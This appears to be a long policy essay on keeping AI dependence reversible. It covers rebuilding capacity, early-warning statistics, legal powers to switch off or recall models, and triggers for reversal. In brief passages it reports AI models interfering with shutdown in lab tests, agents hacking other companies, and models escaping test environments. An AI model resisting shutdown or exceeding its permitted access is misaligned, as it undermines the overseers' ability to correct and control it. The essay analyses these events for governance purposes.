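The point of no return can pass years before the loss becomes visible. Suppose a health service needs 3,000 radiologists to work without AI. It starts with that many, loses a tenth of them each year and hires nobody. Each radiologist can train one new one in five years, who can then train others, so the number can double every five years if we ignore retirements during the rebuilding. If the public would accept ten years of long queues, the service can go back as long as it still has 750 radiologists. It drops below that number in the fourteenth year, while the AI is still reading scans as well as ever and nobody's treatment has changed. If a serious fault is discovered after twenty years, about 365 radiologists are left, and rebuilding would take about 15 years.

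The date depends on what people would tolerate as well as on the number of radiologists. If the public would accept 15 years of queues, the point of no return moves to the twentieth year. Recruiting abroad or training radiologists faster would move it too.

The same arithmetic supports the view that small steps make it harder to reverse course. When the service has 3,000 radiologists, losing one adds less than a day to the time it would take to rebuild. When it has 300, losing one adds about nine days. A minister who saw that number next to the savings from each retirement would have a measure of the harm each step does, which Quinn's self-torturer lacks.

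### Early-warning statistics

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs of a coming collapse that they can detect without knowing where the threshold is. The best-known sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A marble in a deep bowl rolls straight back to the middle after a nudge, but as the bowl flattens, the marble takes longer to return, until one nudge sends it over the edge. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods that use this effect.

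Suppose that a quantity keeps a fraction φ of its deviation from normal in each period and also receives a new random shock:

*x*(next) = φ × *x*(now) + shock

If the shocks are independent and have variance σ², the variance *V* of the deviations settles where *V* = φ²*V* + σ², so *V* = σ² / (1 − φ²). (The formula printed by Fang and colleagues leaves out the squares.) The variance is about 1.3 times σ² when the persistence φ is 0.5, 5.3 times when it is 0.9, and 50 times when it is 0.99. Successive values also become more alike as φ rises, because the correlation between them is φ. Researchers have found that both the variance and this correlation rose in North Atlantic temperature and salinity records from 1900 to 2020, and they take this as evidence that a major ocean current may be approaching collapse.

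A health service could apply the idea by tracking how quickly the backlog of scans clears after each AI outage. If the backlog halves each day, nine tenths of it is gone within four days. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a day, that takes 22 days, and at 1 per cent a day it takes more than seven months. If recovery slowed from one outage to the next, that would be a good warning, provided that radiologists cleared the backlog. If the AI cleared it once it was running again, the figures would only measure the AI's speed.

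These statistics will probably be less useful for AI than for oceans, partly because the records are short. With ten years of quarterly figures, the estimate for a service whose true persistence is 0.5 could easily fall anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8, so nobody could tell a healthy service from one that had slowed considerably.

The method also assumes that a system fluctuates around a fairly steady level and that shocks to it stay about the same size. AI suppliers release new models every few months, and each release is a shock. If shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as quickly as before. Statisticians can remove slow trends from the data, but this requires longer records.

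Some collapses happen without any slowing beforehand. Fang and colleagues explain that a single large shock can push a system out of a state that was still stable. The sudden bankruptcy of an AI supplier might do this to a hospital. A system can also fail because conditions change too fast for it to keep up. In a simple climate model that they reproduce, the temperature adjusts safely when conditions change at a rate of 0.16 and collapses at 0.18. By analogy, a health service might have time to adapt its training if it moved its scans to AI over 20 years, but not if it did so in three.

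False alarms are the last difficulty. Suppose that 20 hospitals in 1,000 are close to collapse, and that a test detects 80 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It will produce 114 alarms, of which only 16 will be real. After a few years, managers would probably stop responding to them.

None of these statistics would have helped in the radiologist example if the service had applied them to the accuracy of its scans, because accuracy stayed the same while the number of radiologists fell smoothly.

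### Indicators of lost reversibility

A more direct approach is to measure dependence itself. Most of the available numbers mainly measure how much people use AI instead. Two hospitals might both let AI read 90 per cent of their scans. In the first, radiologists take turns reading the other 10 per cent unaided and still train students. The second sends its 10 per cent to a contractor abroad. Both use AI equally, but only the first could go back to human readers.

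| Indicator | What it mainly measures | What would make it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made by AI | Adoption | Recording who could take each decision back |
| How often people override AI | Neither, on its own | Planting known errors |
| Time an institution can run without AI | Ability to stop | Testing it, and for longer than a few days |
| Cost of switching | Ability to redirect, if the switch is to another AI supplier | Pricing a return to people as well |
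| Share of AI research that AI does | Adoption, and part of the reversal cost | Checking what researchers can still do unaided |

The override rate that Shu and Wei propose to watch depends on both the AI's accuracy and its reviewers' vigilance. It is 1 per cent if the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch half the errors, but also if the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers catch every error. Airport security measures vigilance separately by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images and counting how many the screeners catch. A hospital could similarly test its reviewers with scans showing known tumours that the AI's report leaves out.

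How long an institution can run without AI is a more relevant measure. British financial regulators already require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and to be able to stay within it. A bank could meet that standard by keeping a second AI supplier on standby, so the rule would need to require banks to manage without any AI. Even then, a bank that could cope for two days might not cope for ten years.

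Switching costs have the same ambiguity. The State Department's move from Anthropic to OpenAI within days is evidence only of how easily it could change suppliers. The developers who turned down METR's paid tasks gave a better measure, because the pay they refused is a minimum price for going back to working without AI. Tracking that price from year to year would be useful.

The share of research that AI does measures adoption, but it also indicates part of what a laboratory would lose by giving up AI's help. If the laboratory's models improved twice as fast with that help, giving it up would halve their rate of improvement. If they improved four times as fast, the laboratory would lose three quarters of its speed. This assumes that its researchers still know how to work alone.

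### Trial withdrawals

The most direct test is to switch the AI off for a while, as in the drills that might help staff keep their skills. A service that did this every year would see the trend. In the radiologist example, its unaided capacity would be 90 per cent after one year, 81 per cent after two and 73 per cent after three, a decade before the point of no return. Payroll records would give the same figures, but the trial is still worth running because it can show what a headcount misses, such as whether the remaining radiologists have lost their skill and how close they may be to the kind of threshold that Park and colleagues model.

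The strongest argument against trials is that they can hurt people. On the earlier figures for a service in its tenth year, doctors in a region with 100 cancer patients in the trial month would miss 17 more tumours. The service could reduce this harm by letting the AI read the same scans in the background and releasing its findings at the end of each day. Doctors would then find the missed tumours hours late instead of months late. But they might take less care if they knew that the AI would check their work that evening, and such a trial would not test what happens when the AI is really gone.

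A trial can also give false reassurance. Suppose each of ten regions has kept a fifth of the radiologists it would need. If the service tests one region at a time and lets it borrow radiologists from the other nine, that region has twice as many as it needs. All ten regions would pass, yet the country could read only a fifth of its scans. Managers who know the date of a trial will also prepare for it, and staff can get through a month by working overtime and postponing routine appointments, but they could not do that for years.

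A failed trial can mislead in the other direction, because people who are out of practice may recover within weeks. Trials should therefore last long enough to measure how quickly people improve, but a company in a race may be unable to accept the longer delay. An AI laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast with AI would lose about half a month's progress in a month without it, while its rivals continued. It could lose much less by running the trial with one team, and would still learn most of what it needed to know about its researchers' skills.

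No trial shutdown would detect the political point of no return in Kokotajlo's second scenario. If managers switch a system off for a month, with everyone's agreement and a date for switching it back on, they learn nothing about whether anyone could switch it off permanently if the people who profit from it objected.

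## Who can order an AI system withdrawn or switched off today?

In June 2026 the United States government made Anthropic switch off an AI model that the company wanted to keep running. Days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and had given a small group of customers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the effect a global kill switch in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

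The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set by statute.

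Export control law lets the Commerce Department write privately to a company and require a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive. It is unclear whether a model's reply to a prompt counts as an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the user never sees the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could argue that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its replies, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert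 can sometimes work out the original code from it.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, though he points out that in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the suit could settle the legal question, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how to release future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

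A government that can order an AI system withdrawn or switched off may not need to do so often. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An executive order that month had described government vetting before release as voluntary. By October the administration had a framework for such vetting but had not published it, and Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it amounted to licensing.

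### Deletion orders and bills before Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed to delete its facial recognition data and models and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

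These FTC settlements involved small, specialised systems. Each case rested on how the company had treated its customers, so the FTC would have little basis for acting against an honest company with a dangerous model. Deletion is also an odd remedy for anyone who wants to keep options open, because it is permanent, while an order to lock the weights away would let officials change their minds. Deletion makes more sense when the aim is to stop a company profiting from data it should never have had.

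California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Stix and colleagues note that these incidents include loss of control. The law provides for fines but gives no official the power to withdraw a model, so an official who received a report of lost control would have to ask someone else to stop the model.

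Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would fill this gap, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge what counts as dangerous without them.
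- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended.

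Approval before release lets officials reject a model before anyone depends on it, when refusing is least disruptive. It also makes them decide when they know least about the model's effects, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem, since most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

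A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judges capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### The European Union

The EU has the clearest written power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. Elsewhere the Act uses "withdraw" for stopping further supply of an AI system and "recall" for taking it back from those who already have it. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the text sets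 no such condition for a recall, the harsher step.

The Commission cannot switch anything off itself. A provider that ignores its request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which it might accept for a while if the model earned more than that in Europe.

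The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had caused security incidents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

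By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes doubts about whether it covers models that escape from test environments. This could be a serious gap, because a recall removes a model from the market, and a company may be running a dangerous model on its own servers without ever having put it on the market.

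The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override or reverse its output and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. A radiologist overseeing such a system could therefore stop it at any moment, but the article does not require the hospital to employ anyone who could read the scans once it was off.

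This duty does not apply yet either. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which would probably include a system that reads scans. Many of these rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have to comply by 2030. Once the rules apply, national regulators will be able to withdraw a high-risk system even for a persistent failure to register it or supply the right documents, under the European Commission's *Article 83*.

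Data protection law has had more effect so far. Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT in 2023, and in January 2025 ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still run their own copies.

### China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop it and fix the problem, for example by retraining the model. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign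 against the misuse of AI.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company or research institute uses only internally. They are aimed largely at content, including political content, and many people outside China would not want their own government to have the regulator's power to suspend any chatbot for what it writes.

| Legal power | What officials can order | Main limit | Use by December 2026 |
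|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A company must deny a model to foreigners | Remote use may not be an export | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide |
| FTC Act | A company must delete models and data | Requires an unfair or deceptive practice | Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Rite Aid |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A provider must restrict, withdraw or recall a model | May not reach models that were never on the market | Information requests and an investigation |
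| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A provider must include a way to stop the system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU data protection law | A company must stop processing personal data | Requires a breach of privacy rules | Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| China's generative AI rules | A provider must suspend a service | Covers only services to the public | Part of wider action against AI products |

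Outside China, the orders that stopped or destroyed AI systems relied on laws written for other purposes, which cover exports, deception and misuse of personal data. If a model is dangerous in some other way, officials have to stretch one of these laws to cover it, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June, or negotiate with the company.

### What companies can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than any regulator could act. It can also cut off one customer or one country. AI companies regularly retire old models whether or not their customers agree. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the company cannot withdraw that copy or cut off the people using it.

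Customers then have to find out what depended on the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends searching for every tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that reach them through another supplier. It warns that companies are especially exposed if their software switches automatically to the latest model. Fable 5 was days old and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the June shutdown was probably much easier on customers than losing a model they had used for years.

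Anthropic also tries to make its models accept being switched off. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Anthropic asks the models to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when their aims conflict during the present stage of AI development, because training may have left them with mistaken beliefs or bad values. A model may object, or refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not deceive people, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown or retraining. If Anthropic itself behaved very badly, the model should stop helping and stay passive. Anthropic also writes that people should be extremely cautious about giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could later take back, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

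Anthropic's constitution deals more directly with irrevocable power than any of the laws above, but no outsider can enforce it, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Training is also an imperfect way to instil such rules, and in laboratory tests some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Legal and practical power

The EU has a clearer legal text than the United States but less reach. If the Commission requested a recall, an American company could withdraw its model from the 27 member states and keep running it everywhere else. The US Commerce Department relied on a doubtful reading of export law, yet it removed two models worldwide in an evening because the company and its staff were within reach of American courts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States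 and about 15 per cent was in China.

Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision by a government they had not elected. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". European data centres alone would not have kept the model running, since Anthropic held the weights. But they would make it easier for European governments to stop a model, because inspectors could go to the building.

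Data centre owners also have some of this power. A cloud company could cut off an AI developer that rents its machines, though it would lose the rent and might face a lawsuit. According to Rozenshtein, the partner that reported the flaw in Fable was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

A right to stop is of little use to an organisation that cannot work without AI. EU law makes banks plan for part of this problem. Since January 2025 they have had to keep exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions, so that they can move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. Like the British rule on disruption, the EU rule lets a bank rely on a second AI company.

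Practical power to switch off an AI is weakest when it has spread across many countries and nobody controls it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines drastic measures that one government could in principle take alone and at short notice. None was sure to work, and all risked serious harm to people who depend on the same networks and equipment. Limiting beforehand what an AI system can reach would be much easier. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which a hospital or bank can do today without any new law.

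## Who should decide to reverse, and on what trigger?

When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it decided for users in every country, most of whom cannot vote in American elections. A national parliament has a better claim to decide for its own citizens. But some citizens will be on the losing side of any vote, and it is not obvious why they should have to accept the result.

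### Majority rule and decisions that last

The political scientists Claus Offe and Bernd Guggenberger raised this problem in West Germany in the early 1980s, when elected governments were building nuclear power stations despite strong protests. They argued that a defeated minority has a reason to obey as long as it may win next time and undo what the majority did. Opponents of a tax can repeal it if they win the next election, but opponents of nuclear power cannot make the waste go away. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, quotes Offe's remark that the waste will determine the living conditions of later generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature. A majority that produces such waste takes away the minority's chance to undo the decision, which is what made it fair to bind the minority.

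Vobruba (2006), drawing on Offe, argues in *The Limits of Legitimation* that the losers of a majority decision are more likely to accept it the more clearly they can expect a later majority to be able to reverse it. They are less likely to accept it if they have far more at stake than the winners, or if they live together in a region that could break away. If the health service stops training radiologists, patients with a rare cancer that the AI misses suffer a lasting loss and have much more at stake than everyone else.

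The power to repeal a law is of limited help because, as Andrae stresses, repeal may not undo the law's consequences. Parliament could quickly withdraw permission for AI to read scans, but that would not bring back the radiologists. Some politicians see irreversibility as an advantage, since a leader who wants a legacy may prefer a policy that her successors cannot undo. In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank publicly called the euro irreversible.

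The obvious reply is that almost every law has lasting effects. Closing a school changes its pupils' lives for good, yet few people would call the vote to close it unfair. Hohnerlein (2020) argues in *Recht und demokratische Reversibilität* that a democracy has to accept the practical after-effects of earlier decisions, but that a legal barrier that stops a new majority from changing the law, such as a constitutional clause, needs special justification. On this view, a majority may let radiology die out, but it needs a very good reason to forbid later majorities to revive it.

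The distinction is hard to maintain for AI. A party that wanted to commit the country to AI for good would achieve more by closing the radiology schools than by amending the constitution, since a later parliament can amend a constitution again but cannot quickly produce experienced teachers. Hohnerlein partly allows for this, because his legitimate reasons for making a rule hard to change include protecting future majorities from a practical loss of their power to shape policy. A constitutional duty to keep enough radiologists might be justified on that ground.

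Another reply is that if the majority may not decide, a minority will. Zippelius (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, made this argument against some critics who claimed that majority rule did not extend to questions of survival. He answered that a society most needs a binding decision on exactly those questions. He mentioned the old Polish parliament, where the *liberum veto* let a single member block everything, with destructive results. His objection also applies to AI. If a minority could forbid the health service to use AI because the change might be permanent, it would be deciding for the patients whose tumours the AI would have found.

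Offe did not want to abandon majority rule either. According to Chaloupek's review *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (2004), he wanted to modify it, for example through federal procedures and more proportional representation. He also suggested letting majorities decide when to hold a vote and whether to settle a question by voting at all, which Chaloupek found rather vague. The nuclear argument supports a more specific change, requiring more of a majority that closes an option than of one that leaves it open. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A government that wanted to stop training radiologists could face the same requirement, which would give the losing side one chance to win an election before the decision took effect.

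### One holder, a majority or everyone

Suppose a country has three regions that share an AI system for reading scans. The North and South both depend on the system, which is worth £4 billion a year to the North and £3 billion to the South. The East loses £5 billion a year because the system misses a cancer that is common there. Each region votes in its own interest.

| Yearly gain or loss (North, South, East) | Total | Any one region may stop it | Two of three may stop it | All three must agree to stop it |
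|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +3, −5 | +2 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| +4, +3, −12 | −5 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| +4, −1, −12 | −9 | Stops | Stops | Continues |

In the first row, the system does more good than harm, but the East shuts it down if it can do so alone. In the second row, the fault is much worse, but the majority keeps the system because the harm falls on someone else. Once the fault also reaches the South, two regions want to stop, but the North still profits and vetoes the shutdown under the unanimity rule.

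The rules also determine who can demand money. In the first row, if the East could stop the system alone, it could ask the other two for up to £7 billion a year to leave it running, although £5 billion would cover its losses. Under the unanimity rule in the last row, the North could demand up to £13 billion to give up a system worth £4 billion to it. Under majority rule in the second row, the East could win the South's vote by paying it slightly more than £3 billion, but then the victims would be paying to end their own harm.

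Governments know that procedural rules affect who gets money. Vobruba describes how Spain, in the negotiations on the EU's Treaty of Nice, insisted that any change to the Cohesion Fund's rules require unanimity until 2007, rather than openly defending the payments it received from the fund. This gave Spain a veto. With AI, the number of such veto holders would grow, because technologies tend to gather economic and political interests before regulators catch up, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. A unanimity rule that seems harmless in an AI system's first year could therefore make the system impossible to withdraw by its tenth.

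Regions can also make honest mistakes. Suppose that in any year each region has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the system is dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing if it really is. If the regions judge independently, the chances are:

| Rule for stopping | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year | Chance of stopping a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one region | 14% | 99% |
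| Two of three | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% |

For three regions, the majority rule looks like the best compromise unless a missed danger would be catastrophic. The single-holder rule gets much worse as the number of holders grows. If any one of the EU's 27 member states could stop a system for the whole union, a mistaken stop would happen in about three years out of four.

A better arrangement might let one holder stop a system briefly and require a majority to keep it off. Similarly, under EU chemicals law, a member state that sees an urgent risk may restrict a substance on its own territory at once, and the European Commission then has 60 days to decide whether the restriction can stand. If any of the three regions could stop the AI for three days, mistaken stops would interrupt service for less than half a day a year on average.

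This works for stopping an AI system, which one official can do. A government that wants to undo the system's effects or redirect its use has to spend money for years and get thousands of people to work differently. Vobruba notes that a command is easy to issue but may be very hard to enforce, whereas a unanimous decision is hard to reach but needs almost no enforcement. A regulator can order hospitals to switch off an AI system, but a plan to rebuild radiology over ten years would have to survive several elections, so it needs a larger majority from the start.

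### When the switch becomes a weapon

A country that can switch off AI that other countries depend on has leverage over them. Russia used its gas supply this way in April 2022, when it cut off Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in roubles. The more a country depends on a foreign AI system, the more it would give up to keep it. A government could also use a switch against its own citizens, for example by threatening to withdraw AI services from a city that had voted for the opposition.

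Giving many people the power to stop an AI makes it more likely that somebody will stop a dangerous one, but it also lets each of them use that power to threaten others. Time limits on stops would ease this conflict, because a threat to stop a hospital's AI for three days is much weaker than a threat to stop it for good. A law could also require anyone who uses this power to give reasons that a court can review, and to exempt essential services unless those services are the danger.

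Even an honest withdrawal hurts people. Some blind people use AI to describe their surroundings and may have no earlier arrangement to return to. Vobruba observes that democracies often don't let the majority decide a question that is vital to a minority and marginal to everyone else, such as the right to use a minority language. Blind users could make that claim against a withdrawal, just as the East's cancer patients could make it against continuing. Neither claim should automatically win, but exempting blind users from a general ban would burden the majority very little.

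Companies will claim compensation, and the size of the claim depends on what the government promised them. Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out law allowed each company to generate a certain amount of electricity before closing its plants. Hohnerlein explains that the country's highest court found the faster phase-out of 2011 partly unconstitutional because the earlier closing dates kept companies from using their full allowance and the law did not compensate them. The 2002 promise therefore made the 2011 phase-out more expensive. A health service that guaranteed a supplier 15 years of business could face the same problem, whereas a supplier that had agreed to a withdrawal condition at the start would have little basis for a claim.

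### Discretion or a condition set in advance

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a review, a pause or a withdrawal. The alternative is to let a minister decide when to act. She can take account of things that nobody foresaw, but suppliers and hospital managers will lobby her, and the evidence will seldom be conclusive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that, because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure leads officials to allow a larger catch. A minister who reads one ambiguous study of the AI after another is likely to keep it in use for the same reason.

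A trigger avoids this only if somebody chooses its level well. Suppose the health service tests its AI every month on 1,000 scans with known tumours, and the AI normally misses 30. If the service withdraws the AI after 40 misses in a month, chance alone will cause a withdrawal in about two years out of five. Chance will almost never produce 50 misses, but with that limit the service would take about 15 months to react if the AI worsened to an average of 40 a month. The service could use both limits, with 40 misses starting a review and 50 starting a pause.

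Stock markets have tested triggers repeatedly. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices have fallen by a set amount, to give investors time to think. American exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. The first threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 per cent. Regulators had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5 per cent, and trading stopped even though the market had not crashed. Regulators then changed the thresholds to percentages. On four days in March 2020, a 7 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and the market did not reach the second threshold of 13 per cent on any of them.

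China's stock-market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again within half an hour of opening on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were so close together that after the first halt investors rushed to sell before the second one trapped them. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, reproduces it in a model. The rule seems to have made those two days worse, but it did not cause the whole slump, since Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after it was suspended.

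An AI trigger could have the same effect. If a government announced that it would freeze new deployments once AI was reading 60 per cent of the country's scans, every hospital that had not yet switched would have a reason to hurry. A fixed capability threshold can also go out of date, as thresholds set in Dow points did, and in AI this could happen within months. A false alarm would be more serious in a hospital than in a market. A market reopens after 15 minutes with the same traders and shares, but a hospital that has stopped using AI has to find somebody to read the scans.

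### Company thresholds

The largest AI developers have written their own triggers. Their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help in making biological weapons, and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. A good trigger should make people act on doubt, as both companies did.

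Companies also changed the rules. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so it no longer covered some attacks by insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracked, while in September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger. Google DeepMind also extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

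Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the third version because, it argued, stopping alone while rivals continued would not make the world safer. By November, Amodei was asking for a law imposing capability thresholds on every frontier company. Both positions follow from the view that a company would lose too much by honouring a trigger its rivals ignore. They also suggest that a trigger is weak if the company it restrains can rewrite it, particularly when the threshold is close and the commercial cost of stopping is highest.

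These frameworks would not protect the health service even if every company followed them, because none is triggered by how many radiologists a country has left. They mostly concern what a model can do, and they take effect before a company releases the model or when it adds safeguards.

### Laws that expire unless someone renews them

Another kind of trigger is a date. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He had worked out from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about that time. He thought the power to repeal a law was not equivalent to having it expire, because factions and vested interests can block a repeal that most people want. Madison answered that laws with an expiry date would make property and contracts insecure, and that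 people who leave a law in place can be taken to consent to it.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea, proposing that major new laws and institutions should end after, say, 20 years unless legislators reauthorise them. He thinks this especially useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with rights for AI systems or the governance of a project to build AGI. Because 20 years might be far too long if AI greatly speeds up events, he suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. He also considers rules that take effect only when a condition is met, such as limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

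His main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Those countries also gained from waiting, because the American member lost its voting majority under the permanent terms. This worked because the other members still mattered to the project when renegotiation began. A country that joined an AGI project on temporary terms might find after five years that the leading member no longer needed it.

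The evidence on whether expiry dates lead to real reviews is mixed. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws, which close public agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. Texas kept its system, in which a permanent commission reviews each agency, and has abolished dozens of agencies. In Britain renewal became a habit, and parliament kept versions of the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in force from 1974 until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it.

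The surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 show both patterns. Congress set 16 of them to expire in 2005, then made 14 permanent. It kept renewing the other two until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power next came up for renewal, in 2015, its opponents could block it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date did not produce a serious review by itself, but it meant that supporters of the law needed the votes of legislators who had new evidence.

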